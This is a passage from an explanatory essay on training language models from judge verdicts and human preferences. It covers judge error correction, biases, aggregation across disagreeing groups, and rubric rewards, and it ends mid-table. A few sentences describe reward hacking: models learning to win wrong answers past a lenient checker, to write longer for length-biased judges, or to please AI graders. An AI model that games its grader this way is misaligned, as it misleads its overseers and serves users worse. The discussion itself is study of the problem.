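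The version with a shared standard deviation divides all three dimensions by the same number and adds them up, which gives a multiple of the response's average log-odds against the rest of its group. Apart from any adjustments by the monitor, it therefore trains on a single number per response, and it still beat the baseline by about ten points. So most of the gain doesn't require normalising the dimensions separately, which added another four points and made the responses shorter.

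Those ten points may come from a more accurate preference model or from a relatively weaker KL penalty. Summing three dimensions makes the advantages larger, by a factor of about 1.7 if the dimensions are unrelated, which weakens the KL penalty by comparison. The tests don't separate the two effects.

The monitor's contribution is also uncertain. Without it, the score peaked at 55.92% after two passes and dropped to 47.82% after five. With it, the score peaked at 56.84% after four passes and was still 56.47% after five. The peaks are less than a point apart, so the monitor's main benefit may be that the developer doesn't have to stop training at the right time. The unmonitored run's drift was only 0.11 at the end of the third pass, below the level at which the monitor intervenes. Unless the drift had been higher earlier, the monitor would have had nothing to correct by then, and some of the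 3.7-point difference at that stage could be chance, since the paper gives only one result for each setting.

The baseline had also peaked before its third pass, so stopping it earlier would have narrowed the gap. Part of GPRL's advantage comes from its shorter responses. Its raw win rate was 48.33%, compared with 40.51% for the baseline, a gap of about 8 points instead of 15. Zhang and colleagues also designed a variant of SPPO for their preference model. It had almost the same raw win rate as GPRL (48.25%), but its responses were 60% longer and its length-controlled win rate was only 37.74%.

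## How far can a judge's verdicts be trusted as measurements?

Every method so far learns from a judge's verdicts, and some of those verdicts will be wrong. Random errors do the least harm. Suppose a judge picks the wrong response in a fixed share e of comparisons, whichever response is better. If the true preference probability is p, then

observed preference = (1 − e) · p + e · (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) · p.

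With e = 0.2, a true preference of 0.60 reads 0.56. The distance from one half shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, so the better model still comes out ahead as long as e is below one half. Anyone who knows e can recover the true figure:

true preference = (observed preference − e) / (1 − 2e).

The division also magnifies sampling error. At e = 0.2, reaching the same precision takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons as with a perfect judge, and at e = 0.4 about 25 times as many.

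A program that marks answers right or wrong can make two kinds of mistake at different rates. If it passes a share f of the incorrect responses and fails a share m of the correct ones, then

observed pass rate = f + (1 − f − m) · true pass rate.

If a judge passes 10% of the responses that should fail (f = 0.1) and fails 20% of those that should pass (m = 0.2), a true pass rate of 60% shows up as 52%. The judge's formula is the special case where both error rates equal e.

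These corrections work only if the error rates are the same for both models. Suppose model A solves 60% of problems and model B solves 55%, and the checker never rejects a correct answer. If it accepts 5% of A's wrong answers but 20% of B's, because B's mistakes look more convincing, the measured scores are 62% for A and 64% for B. Training can produce the same effect within one model, since a wrong answer that the checker accepts earns the same reward as a right one.

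### Errors that favour one kind of response

In open-ended judging, a judge's error rate usually depends on the responses. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists verbosity and sycophancy among the common biases of model judges. A judge biased toward length might wrongly pick the longer response in 30% of the pairs where the shorter one is better, but wrongly pick the shorter response in only 10% of the pairs where the longer one is better. If two models each give the better response in half of the pairs and one always writes more, that model wins 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of comparisons.

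More samples would only make this bias look like a firm result. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) finds that two models typically need to differ by about 11 percentage points on HumanEval for the gap to be statistically significant, but only by 2 to 4 points when they are compared question by question and their results are averaged over repeated answers.

A judge's verdict can depend on which of two responses it reads first, and researchers can measure this bias without knowing which response is better. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did so in *TASTE*, a benchmark that asks models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Swapping the proposals moved the models' preference probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. If a proposal scores 0.70 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, averaging the two gives 0.575 and removes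 any fixed advantage for the first position. But averaging does not make a judge better at identifying the preferred proposal, and the models with the largest shifts tended to be less accurate even after their results were averaged over both orders.

They also found a bias that averaging can't reduce. Each proposal answered a motivating question, but the instructions told both people and models not to focus on how well it answered it. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' written justifications relied on that question 42% of the time, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question raised accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

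A panel of several judges helps only if their errors differ. *TIGER* (2026), which trains models to generate research ideas that suit a particular researcher, gives some reason to doubt that they do. It trained separate reward models from the same base model on ratings by three AI models and two PhD researchers. It then tested how often each reward model ranked a pair of ideas in the same order as each of the five raters.

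| Reward model trained on ratings by | Agreement with the AI raters | Agreement with the PhD researchers |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model | 76–92% | 46–67% |
| A PhD researcher | 60–72% | 75–80% |

The three AI raters share tastes that the two researchers do not. Polling all three would give a confident verdict that either researcher might well reject. Two people are a very small sample, and others may have tastes closer to the models', but agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

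### How well do judges match experts?

Baig and colleagues struggled to get the trustworthy labels they needed to test models. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. Their first judgements agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% among revised judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence.

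The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs that such a researcher scored at least two points apart. Other researchers agree with the labels on these pairs an estimated 77% of the time. The best model in the August 2026 tests, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other models agreed less often, down to about 41%, and none of them was clearly better than chance. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so even Fable 5 is only about two standard errors above chance.

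Agreement with fallible labels understates accuracy. Suppose each pair has a right answer and two researchers each get it wrong with probability e, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is (1 − e)² + e². Setting this to 0.77 gives e of about 0.13, so a researcher would be right 87% of the time. By the formula for a judge with random errors, a model that matches the labels 60% of the time would be right about 64% of the time. The gap between people and models would grow from 17 points in agreement to 23 points in accuracy.

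This calculation treats every disagreement as a mistake. In 17% of the disagreements the team analysed, one researcher had indeed misread the proposal. But 23% came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. Those pairs may have no single right answer.

More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences gave mixed results, and the models often picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a researcher liked. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had the resources for a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The 60%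 therefore measures quick judgements, which are also the kind that are practical to collect by the million for a training run.

### Reading a score from the judge's probabilities

Suppose a judge rates a letter of advice about the brother's loan from 1 to 5, with probabilities of 0.30 for a 3, 0.55 for a 4 and 0.15 for a 5. A trainer could use these in several ways:

- **Draw one digit.** The rating varies from call to call, with a standard deviation of 0.65.
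- **Average ten draws.** The standard deviation falls to 0.21, at ten times the cost.
- **Take the most probable digit.** This always gives 4, but so would a better letter with probabilities of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40.
- **Take the expected score.** This is 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.15 = 3.85, from a single call with no sampling noise. The better letter gets 4.35.

As with multiple-choice answers, this shortcut is exact only if the judge doesn't reason before giving its score. A judge that overrates long letters will also overrate them in its expected score.

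In the *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) used expected scores to build preference data on a large scale. They generated responses with 24 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt. Whole-digit scores would have left many ties, because if all 24 models answer a prompt, at least five responses must share a digit.

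The judge's scores for the four aspects (truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following) were highly correlated. Good responses may be good in every way, or the four scores may all reflect a single overall judgement. In either case, the extra questions add little. If each pair of aspects had a correlation of 0.9 and all four had the same spread, their average would have a correlation of 0.96 with helpfulness alone. For a later stage of training, in which the judge had to score new responses at every step, Xu and colleagues asked only about helpfulness. They also switched from a judge with 235 billion parameters to one with 27 billion, which did at least as well on outside tests of preference judgement.

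Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses protects against random errors. If response quality and the judge's errors both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the judge would put two randomly chosen responses in the wrong order 25% of the time, but the highest- and lowest-scoring of 24 less than 1% of the time. On average, though, half of the score gap between those two responses is error. Random errors vary from prompt to prompt and largely cancel over a training run. If the errors come from a bias toward length, the longer response will tend to win on prompt after prompt, and the model will learn to write longer responses.

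During preference training, the larger Apertus model's average response grew from 253 to 495 tokens, and its score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval rose from 25.9 to 59.4. Its scores on two tests of instruction following, which programs can mark, changed by no more than one point, so the extra length didn't make the model worse at following instructions. But another language model judged AlpacaEval, so we can't tell from its scores how much of the rise people would endorse.

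### How accurate does a training judge have to be?

Instruction following is one of the few tasks where a judge's verdicts can be compared with programmatic checks. Xu and colleagues trained one copy of the smaller Apertus model, with 8 billion parameters, using programs that checked whether each response obeyed constraints such as a required format. They trained another using the judge's verdicts on which responses were most helpful. On IFEval, a test of such constraints, the starting model scored 80.2, the copy trained with checkers 85.8, and the copy trained with the judge 86.1. On a multi-turn test, the copy trained with checkers scored 83.0 and the copy trained with the judge 81.4. The two copies trained on different prompts, so this isn't a clean comparison of rewards, but the judge's verdicts evidently carried much of the same information even though the judge didn't check any constraint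 directly.

Plesner and colleagues looked for a more general relationship between a judge's accuracy and the results of training. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical questions, and also trained the largest on legal and financial questions. The judge decided whether each response met the criteria in a rubric. They measured each judge's agreement with three frontier models and used the same three to grade the trained models.

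The F₁ score measures a judge's agreement by combining the share of its "criterion met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria that it finds. A perfect judge scores 1. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 31B had an F₁ of 0.83 and Gemma 4 26B had 0.76, yet training with either judge produced an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 0.34, one of the best results. Qwen3 8B, judging its own training, had almost the same F₁ as Gemma 4 26B, about 0.76, but it ended up worse than before training, one of the worst results.

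This is partly because some errors cancel. If a judge wrongly fails all the responses in a GRPO group on the same criterion, agreement falls, but every reward drops by the same amount and no advantage changes. If the judge makes that mistake for just one response, agreement falls by much less, but the ranking may change. F₁ also counts every criterion equally, while the reward gives some criteria more weight. Plesner and colleagues did not analyse which errors caused which outcomes, so it remains unclear why self-judging failed. The judge may have had the same blind spots as the model it was grading.

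Very inaccurate judges did damage. With LFM2 24B as the judge (F₁ of 0.54), the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell well below its starting score on the harder medical questions, though the 8-billion-parameter model still improved a little. The paper sets no threshold for acceptable error, and these results wouldn't support one.

In the same paper, grading 1,000 medical tasks cost an estimated $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three reference models. Averaged over all three domains, training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge came within 1 point, on a 100-point scale, of training with the best judge tested. Using the least expensive judge that agreed with the reference models on at least 80% of criteria cost even less. This came within 2.7 points of the best judge on average, but it fell 6.2 points short on the full set of medical questions and achieved less than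 half of the possible improvement there.

The team chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, so a developer in a new domain couldn't count on choosing as well. The team didn't train any model with the three expensive reference judges, so the study can't show how much better those judges might have been. Any taste that the cheap and expensive judges share would also count as success. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no errors. This is reassuring about individual criteria, but it is little evidence of whether people would prefer the trained models' responses.

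### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

If people label even a small sample of the pairs, a developer can estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose a judge gives model A a win rate of 55% over 10,000 pairs. On 100 further pairs that people also labelled, the judge gives A 56% and people give it 50%. The judge appears to overstate A's win rate by six points, so the corrected estimate is 49%.

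This estimate is unbiased, but it is noisy because the sample is small. If the judge and the person disagree on 20% of pairs, the correction has a standard error of about 4.4 points, hardly better than the 5 points from using the 100 human labels alone. Weighting the correction optimally reduces this to 4.0 points. Frankel and colleagues prove that no unbiased combination of this type can do better, even with unlimited machine labels. The limit is √(S/n), where n is the number of human labels and S is the part of the variance in human labels that the judge's verdicts don't explain.

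They propose accepting some of the judge's bias in exchange for less noise. Their estimator applies only part of the correction, with weight a, which leaves a bias of (1 − a) · B, where B is the judge's full bias. The best weight is

a = B² / (B² + S/n).

When the judge is nearly unbiased, a is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the machine labels; a is close to 1 when the judge is badly biased or human labels are plentiful. The table applies the formulas to a judge that has a bias of five points and disagrees with people on 20% of pairs, assuming unlimited machine labels. Each entry is the typical error in percentage points, including both bias and noise.

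| Method | 100 human labels | 1,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels only | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Human labels only | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Best unbiased combination | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Partial correction | 3.1 | 1.2 |

The method helps most when human labels are scarce, but that is also when B is hardest to estimate. With 100 labels, the estimate of a five-point bias has a standard error of more than four points. *ABC-Align* applies the formulas to gradients (the parameter changes that training computes at each step) rather than to a single win rate, so it can keep adjusting its weights as new batches arrive. Frankel and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier ways of combining human and machine labels in experiments on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

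The correction also assumes that the human-labelled examples come from the same distribution as the rest. That is reasonable for a fixed dataset, but a model's outputs shift during training towards whatever the judge rewards, so the correction, like a reward model, needs fresh human labels as the model changes. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the AI commentator Mowshowitz describes a possible result of training against a judge. He thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is his impression from using the model and reading others' reactions, not a measurement, and it doesn't establish that training against a grader was the cause.

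## Whose preference is averaged when people disagree?

Before human labels can be used to correct a judge, someone has to decide which humans to ask. Suppose half of a chatbot's users believe that relatives should help each other, and 80% of them would choose a letter advising a loan to the brother over a letter advising refusal. Only 30% of the other half would. The probability that a user prefers the loan letter is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If only a fifth of the annotators believe that relatives should help each other, the same calculation gives 0.40, and training favours the refusal letter.

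In general, the preference probability is an average over groups of people:

P(y ≻ y′) = Σ w_g · P_g(y ≻ y′), summing over groups g,

where w_g is the weight of group g. More comparisons make each group's preference P_g more precise, and a survey can show how many users belong to each group. But neither can settle whether the weights should follow the users, the general public or the people whom the advice affects, such as the brother. If nobody chooses the weights, the recruitment of annotators sets them by default.

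### Three groups and a cycle

Averaging can produce a cycle even if no individual has cyclic preferences. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three groups, here taken to be equally large. Group 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, group 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and group 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. Each group is indifferent between the responses in the other two pairs, which counts as ½. Then

P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = 2/3,

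and in the same way P(y₁ ≻ y₃) = P(y₃ ≻ y₂) = 2/3. Three groups with the complete rankings y₂ > y₁ > y₃, y₁ > y₃ > y₂ and y₃ > y₂ > y₁ would give the same figures.

Each of the three responses beats one rival two-thirds of the time and loses to the other equally often, so a method that fits one score per response gives all three the same score. Those scores make always writing y₁ look as good as any other policy, although people prefer y₂ to y₁ two-thirds of the time. The Nash solution is to write each response a third of the time. Every response is preferred to this mixture exactly half the time, so no policy can beat it.

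Small changes in the population can change which response the single-score method chooses. If group 1 makes up 32% of people and the other two groups 34% each, y₁ gets the highest score, and a model trained without a KL penalty would always choose it. If group 1 makes up 34% and the others 33% each, the model would always choose y₂. The Nash solution's probabilities for the three responses change only slightly, from 34%, 34% and 32% to 33%, 33% and 34%.

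Munos and colleagues consider the mixture better aligned with diverse preferences. It treats the groups more evenly but doesn't necessarily make people happier on average. If equal-sized groups with complete rankings value their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0 points, every policy averages 1 point per person. The mixture also leaves to chance which advice a user gets about the brother.

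### Standard training ignores how much people care

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who is choosing. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such choices ranks responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives, which is its expected preference against a randomly chosen response.

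With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a response with a higher true average win rate must have a higher best-fitting score. Munos and colleagues showed that the best-fitting scores give correct average win rates, and raising a response's score always raises its predicted win rate.

One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The values below are invented to fit this example.

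| Students | Share | Value of answer with grant information | Value of answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 80% | 7 | 8 |
| Lower-income | 20% | 10 | 1 |
| Average | | 7.6 | 6.6 |

If every student picks the answer they value more, the answer without the information wins 80% of comparisons. Training then removes the information, and the average value falls by one point. But if lower-income students valued the answer without the information at 8 instead of 1, its average would be 8.0 and removing the information would be right. The comparisons are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank responses by their average value.

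Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving more weight to strong preferences could let the people with the most extreme views decide what a model does. This weighting would also reward people for exaggerating, though a Borda count can give annotators reasons to misreport their preferences too.

### How much average welfare can training lose?

Real people are less predictable than these students. They often choose inconsistently between responses they value almost equally, so their choices contain some information about how strong their preferences are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this helps. They assume that each person assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which a response's score is κ times its value. The larger κ is, the more reliably people choose the response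 they value more. The "distortion" of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves.

Suppose κ = 5. A fifth of people value response A at 1 and all other responses at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and all other responses at 0.1. When A is compared with another response, the minority chooses A 99.3% of the time and the majority chooses it 37.8% of the time. Overall, A wins almost exactly 50% of comparisons (0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378), even though its average value is 0.20 and every other response's is 0.08.

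The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves their choices only about four times as far from 50%, because a probability can't exceed 100%. All the comparisons look like coin flips, so nobody can tell from them which response is A. If there are many responses, someone who guesses will probably miss A and get 0.08 instead of 0.20.

Gölz and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

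(κ/2) · (1 + exp(−κ)) / (1 − exp(−κ)).

Nash learning achieves this bound. The proven guarantee for a single score with no KL limit is weaker and equals the square of the same expression.

| κ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst case for Nash learning | Guarantee for a single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

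The single score's true worst case may be better than this guarantee, but for large κ it is at least about twice that of Nash learning. If training must stay close to the starting model, the Nash bound still holds, while the single score's worst case grows exponentially with κ. This can happen when people mostly compare responses that the starting model almost never writes. The scores then fit those comparisons well but can misrank the responses the model does write. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the loss is as severe when the comparisons come from the starting model's responses.

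These results describe worst cases, so they don't estimate the loss on ordinary prompts. They also assume that a value of 1 means the same for everyone, which no comparison can confirm.

### What knowing the annotator adds

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in DPO. In one of its examples, three equally common types of reader assign these rewards to summaries of different lengths.

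| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Chance of beating a random summary | 49.9% | 50.2% | 49.9% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it narrowly wins the Borda count, so DPO favours it. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons aren't enough to identify which response has the highest average reward, even if choices become more consistent as the difference in reward grows.

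If the trainer knows which pairs of verdicts came from the same person, it can estimate how much people differ and partly correct DPO. If every type of reader judges every pair, the trainer can find the right policy by keeping only the unanimous verdicts. Among these, the odds of the medium summary beating the short one are exp(1 − 3 + 1) to 1, where the exponent is the sum of the three readers' reward differences. A positive sum means that the medium summary has the higher average reward. Here the sum is −1, so the short summary has the higher average reward and wins 73% of the unanimous verdicts.

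The drawback is that only about 9% of the verdicts on this pair would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of reader, any training loss of this kind that finds the right policy must discard all the disagreements.

They tested the method on a public preference dataset, replacing its labels with those of three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Standard DPO agreed with the true average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and training on unanimous verdicts raised this to 71.7%. But they redrew the simulated verdicts for each pair until all three agreed, so each label took more judgements to produce. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores is less wasteful.

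Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards from political groups' answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. If people compared some options more often than others, the Borda ranking could change on 20% of the questions, and the top option could change on 9%.

### Twenty-five verdicts on each item

Preference datasets often have only about three judgements per item, too few to show how opinion divides. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 per item. They took 50 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, annotators rated 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of responses on a five-point scale. In total, 2,296 annotators gave 31,250 judgements.

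The team measured the spread of verdicts by their entropy, which is zero if all 25 people give the same verdict and 2.32 bits if five people choose each of the five options. Most pairs fell towards the high end of this range. On some, the verdicts were spread almost evenly over all the options, from "much better" to "much worse". The people were also a fairly narrow group, all with English as their first language and about 85% from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

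Jiang and colleagues then checked how well automatic scores matched the average human rating. They used six reward models and two model judges, GPT-4o and Prometheus, each with two sets of instructions. A rank correlation of 1 means the responses fall in the same order under both the automatic scores and the average human ratings, and 0 means no relationship. The table shows the average correlation for all 750 responses and for the 30 most disputed, according to four measures of disagreement.

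| Responses | Reward models | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Most disputed by entropy | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Most disputed by Gini impurity (chance that two verdicts differ) | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| Most disputed by share outside the most common verdict | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Most disputed by Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 0.21 | 0.32 |

The paper concludes that models match people less well where people disagree. When disagreement is measured by entropy, the relationship disappears, but two of the eight figures for disputed responses are slightly higher than those for the full set. With 30 responses, a correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.2. Some drop is also to be expected from a perfect judge, because the human ranking of disputed responses is uncertain. These responses tend to have similar average ratings, and if ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, the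 average of 25 has a standard error of 0.28 points.

The "hivemind" in the title refers to the similarity of models' responses. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river and a smaller cluster compared it to a weaver. Training on a single score might contribute to this similarity, because one response can score highest even when people disagree about which is best, but Jiang and colleagues did not test the causes.

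### Is it disagreement or error?

One objection is that many split verdicts come from careless annotators or unclear prompts, in which case averaging them away would be right. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets with three to five annotators per pair of responses. Annotators disagreed substantially on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each.

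| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |

Errors and unclear tasks together account for at most 34% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 46% in HelpSteer2. The objection is therefore partly right, though annotators who notice the same error may also disagree about how much it matters. But the method could understate carelessness, because a mistaken click isn't visible in the text, and a researcher looking for a reason for the disagreement can usually find a difference in length to explain it.

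Standard reward models hide these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined annotator ratings from HelpSteer2. Its scores for two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on which was better, and still by 1.34 points when they strongly disagreed.

Collecting more judgments per item can help separate annotator error from differences in taste. Suppose one response is clearly better, but each annotator independently picks the wrong one 20% of the time. Three annotators will split two to one on 48% of such pairs, so a split is weak evidence that their tastes differ. With 25 annotators, the wrong response would get 12 or more votes less than 0.2% of the time, so independent errors are unlikely to explain a nearly even split.

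Even with 25 verdicts, researchers can't distinguish two firm camps from 25 people who see no difference and guess. They could by asking the same people again, because members of the camps would mostly repeat their answers, while people who guess would repeat theirs only half the time. To test whether an unclear prompt caused the split, researchers can rewrite the prompt to specify what the user wants and see whether the split narrows. Jiang and colleagues revised ambiguous prompts before collecting verdicts, so unclear prompts probably explain less of the disagreement in their data.

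### Modelling and weighting groups

A reward model can represent disagreement by predicting a range of values for each response instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. They tested the models on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model ranked the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 13.4% for a model that predicted a range and ranked responses by the bottom of it. The second model's accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower. Ranking by the bottom of the range avoids responses that score very badly by either standard, which makes sense for safety but could make advice or poetry bland.

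Another approach is to give different groups different responses. If two equally large groups each value a different response at 1 and the other at 0, giving everyone the same mixture of the two responses yields an average value of 0.5, but a model that knows each user's group can achieve 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends this idea to overlapping groups. Training a separate policy for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 policies. The paper's algorithm instead keeps one distribution over responses for each group, combines the distributions of the groups a user belongs to, and updates those distributions from a single comparison per person.

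With enough data, every group gets the same welfare guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, and groups whose members share a favourite response get a much better one. But the precision of each group's guarantee depends on how many of its members take part, so matching the population-wide precision for a group with 1% of users takes about a hundred times as many comparisons in total.

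Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mixture of coffees was worth 1.28 times as much as the Nash solution, but only 1.08 times as much as the new policy. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing advice, and someone must still define the groups in advance.

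*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses explicit weights to decide whose preferences to ask about when human labels are scarce. An AI model predicts everyone's choices, and the method collects human labels where correcting those predictions is most valuable. The value of a correction depends on the expected error, the weight a developer gives the person, and how poorly the current labels represent that person. In one setting, members of a chosen group get double weight, and the same improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for someone with a representation score of 0.7 as for someone with a score of 0.9.

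With this setting, using true labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between training only on AI predictions and training only on true labels. The test used synthetic personas, so it doesn't show how well the method would represent real users. Ding and colleagues use the weights only to collect data, which leaves open how the trained model should balance conflicting preferences.

Shirali and colleagues think a single policy may be better when a model can't tell which group a user belongs to, or when a developer wants a common standard for truth or safety. They consider equal weight for each person the natural default, but note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. They regard the choice as a social and policy question.

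## Can an open-ended task be turned into yes-or-no checks?

Once a developer has decided whose preferences to follow, they can write those preferences down as a list of checks, called a rubric. For the question about the brother's loan, the checks might be whether the response mentions the two earlier loans, whether it suggests something the user could actually say, and whether it avoids insulting the brother. A judge can answer each of these with yes or no. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call a rubric atomic if every item is a yes-or-no question, and analytic if the judge rates several qualities separately.

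Each prompt needs its own rubric, so developers with thousands of prompts have language models write them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, each with a reference answer (a known good response), and asked for 7 to 20 criteria per question. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) in the first four hours. In the reference answer, full correction would take 780 milliequivalents, but a cautious doctor starts with about 150. The model turned this into seven criteria, shown here with the weight each category had in training.

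| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit, a blood measurement | Optional | 0.3 |
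| Doesn't give the full dose without a warning | Pitfall | 0.9 |

A judge model then reads a response y and sets cⱼ(y) to 1 if the response meets criterion j and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

r(y) = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ(y) / Σ wⱼ, summing over criteria j.

Averaging over everything a policy might write turns each cⱼ into a pass rate pⱼ, so

expected reward = Σ wⱼ · pⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

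This holds even if the criteria are related, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. With a single criterion, the average score is the pass rate. Gunjal and colleagues accordingly describe training on right-or-wrong answers as a special case of their method.

Simple averaging therefore works again, as it does for maths problems. Each response needs only one call to the judge, as with a reward model, provided the judge marks all the criteria at once. Seven yes-or-no checks sort all possible responses into at most 2⁷ = 128 classes, so the normalising factor has at most 128 terms.

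### Equal pass rates, unequal preferences

The expected reward still isn't an expected preference. Suppose a rubric has two equally important criteria, and two policies meet them as follows.

| Criteria met | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Only the first | 0 | 1/3 |
| Only the second | 0 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/3 | 0 |

Each criterion has a pass rate of 2/3 under both policies, so both have an expected reward of 2/3. Now suppose a judge prefers whichever response meets more criteria. A wins when it meets both and B meets only one, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. They tie when both responses meet both criteria, which has probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. A loses whenever it meets neither. Counting ties as half,

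P(A ≻ B) = 4/9 + ½ · 2/9 = 5/9.

When A wins, it is always by one criterion, but it sometimes loses by two. A loss by two counts twice as much as a loss by one in the average score, but the same in the win rate.

A's win rate also depends on how the judge combines the criteria. If a response is useful only when it meets both, A's win rate is 2/3. If meeting either one is enough, B never fails and A's win rate is 1/3. People could agree on the criteria and their equal importance and still disagree about which policy is better.

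A developer who keeps every mark for each response can calculate any of these win rates without asking the judge again. The pass rates for individual criteria aren't enough, because they don't show how often a response meets several criteria together. Even with all the marks, someone has to decide how to combine the criteria.

The weights also express preferences. In the bicarbonate rubric, a response that meets every criterion except the recommended dose scores 4.3/5.3 = 0.81. A terse response with the right formula and the right dose, but no explanation, scores 2.9/5.3 = 0.55. Most doctors would presumably prefer the terse response, but to rank it first, the rubric would have to raise the dose's weight from 1.0 to above 2.4.

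A model can also choose the wrong criteria. One science question in the same project is about "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". Its reference answer is one sentence on whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. The model expanded this into seven criteria, one of which requires an explanation of how immulcifiers affect solubility. A response that pointed out the mistake and declined to guess would lose credit on that criterion.

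### Do rubrics train better models?

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
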